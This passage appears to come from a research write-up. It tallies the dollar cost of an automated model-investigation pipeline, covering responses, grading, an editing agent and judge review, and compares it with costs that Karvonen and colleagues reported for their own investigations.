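| 530 responses from the model under study | $9.30 |
| Grading them with the yes-or-no question | $1.90 |
| An agent that proposes edits and writes up the results | $1.00 |
| One review by a separate judge | $0.15 |

The total is about $12. Karvonen and colleagues paid $1.90 per investigation for their evaluation data, including screening and five reviews. That figure excludes the cost of generating responses from the target models, which they ran on their own machines. A full run over 4,714 prompts cost them about $3,300, and the 28,330 investigations for training the smaller model cost about $26,000. They also found that Qwen3.5-397B could do the investigator's job for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.
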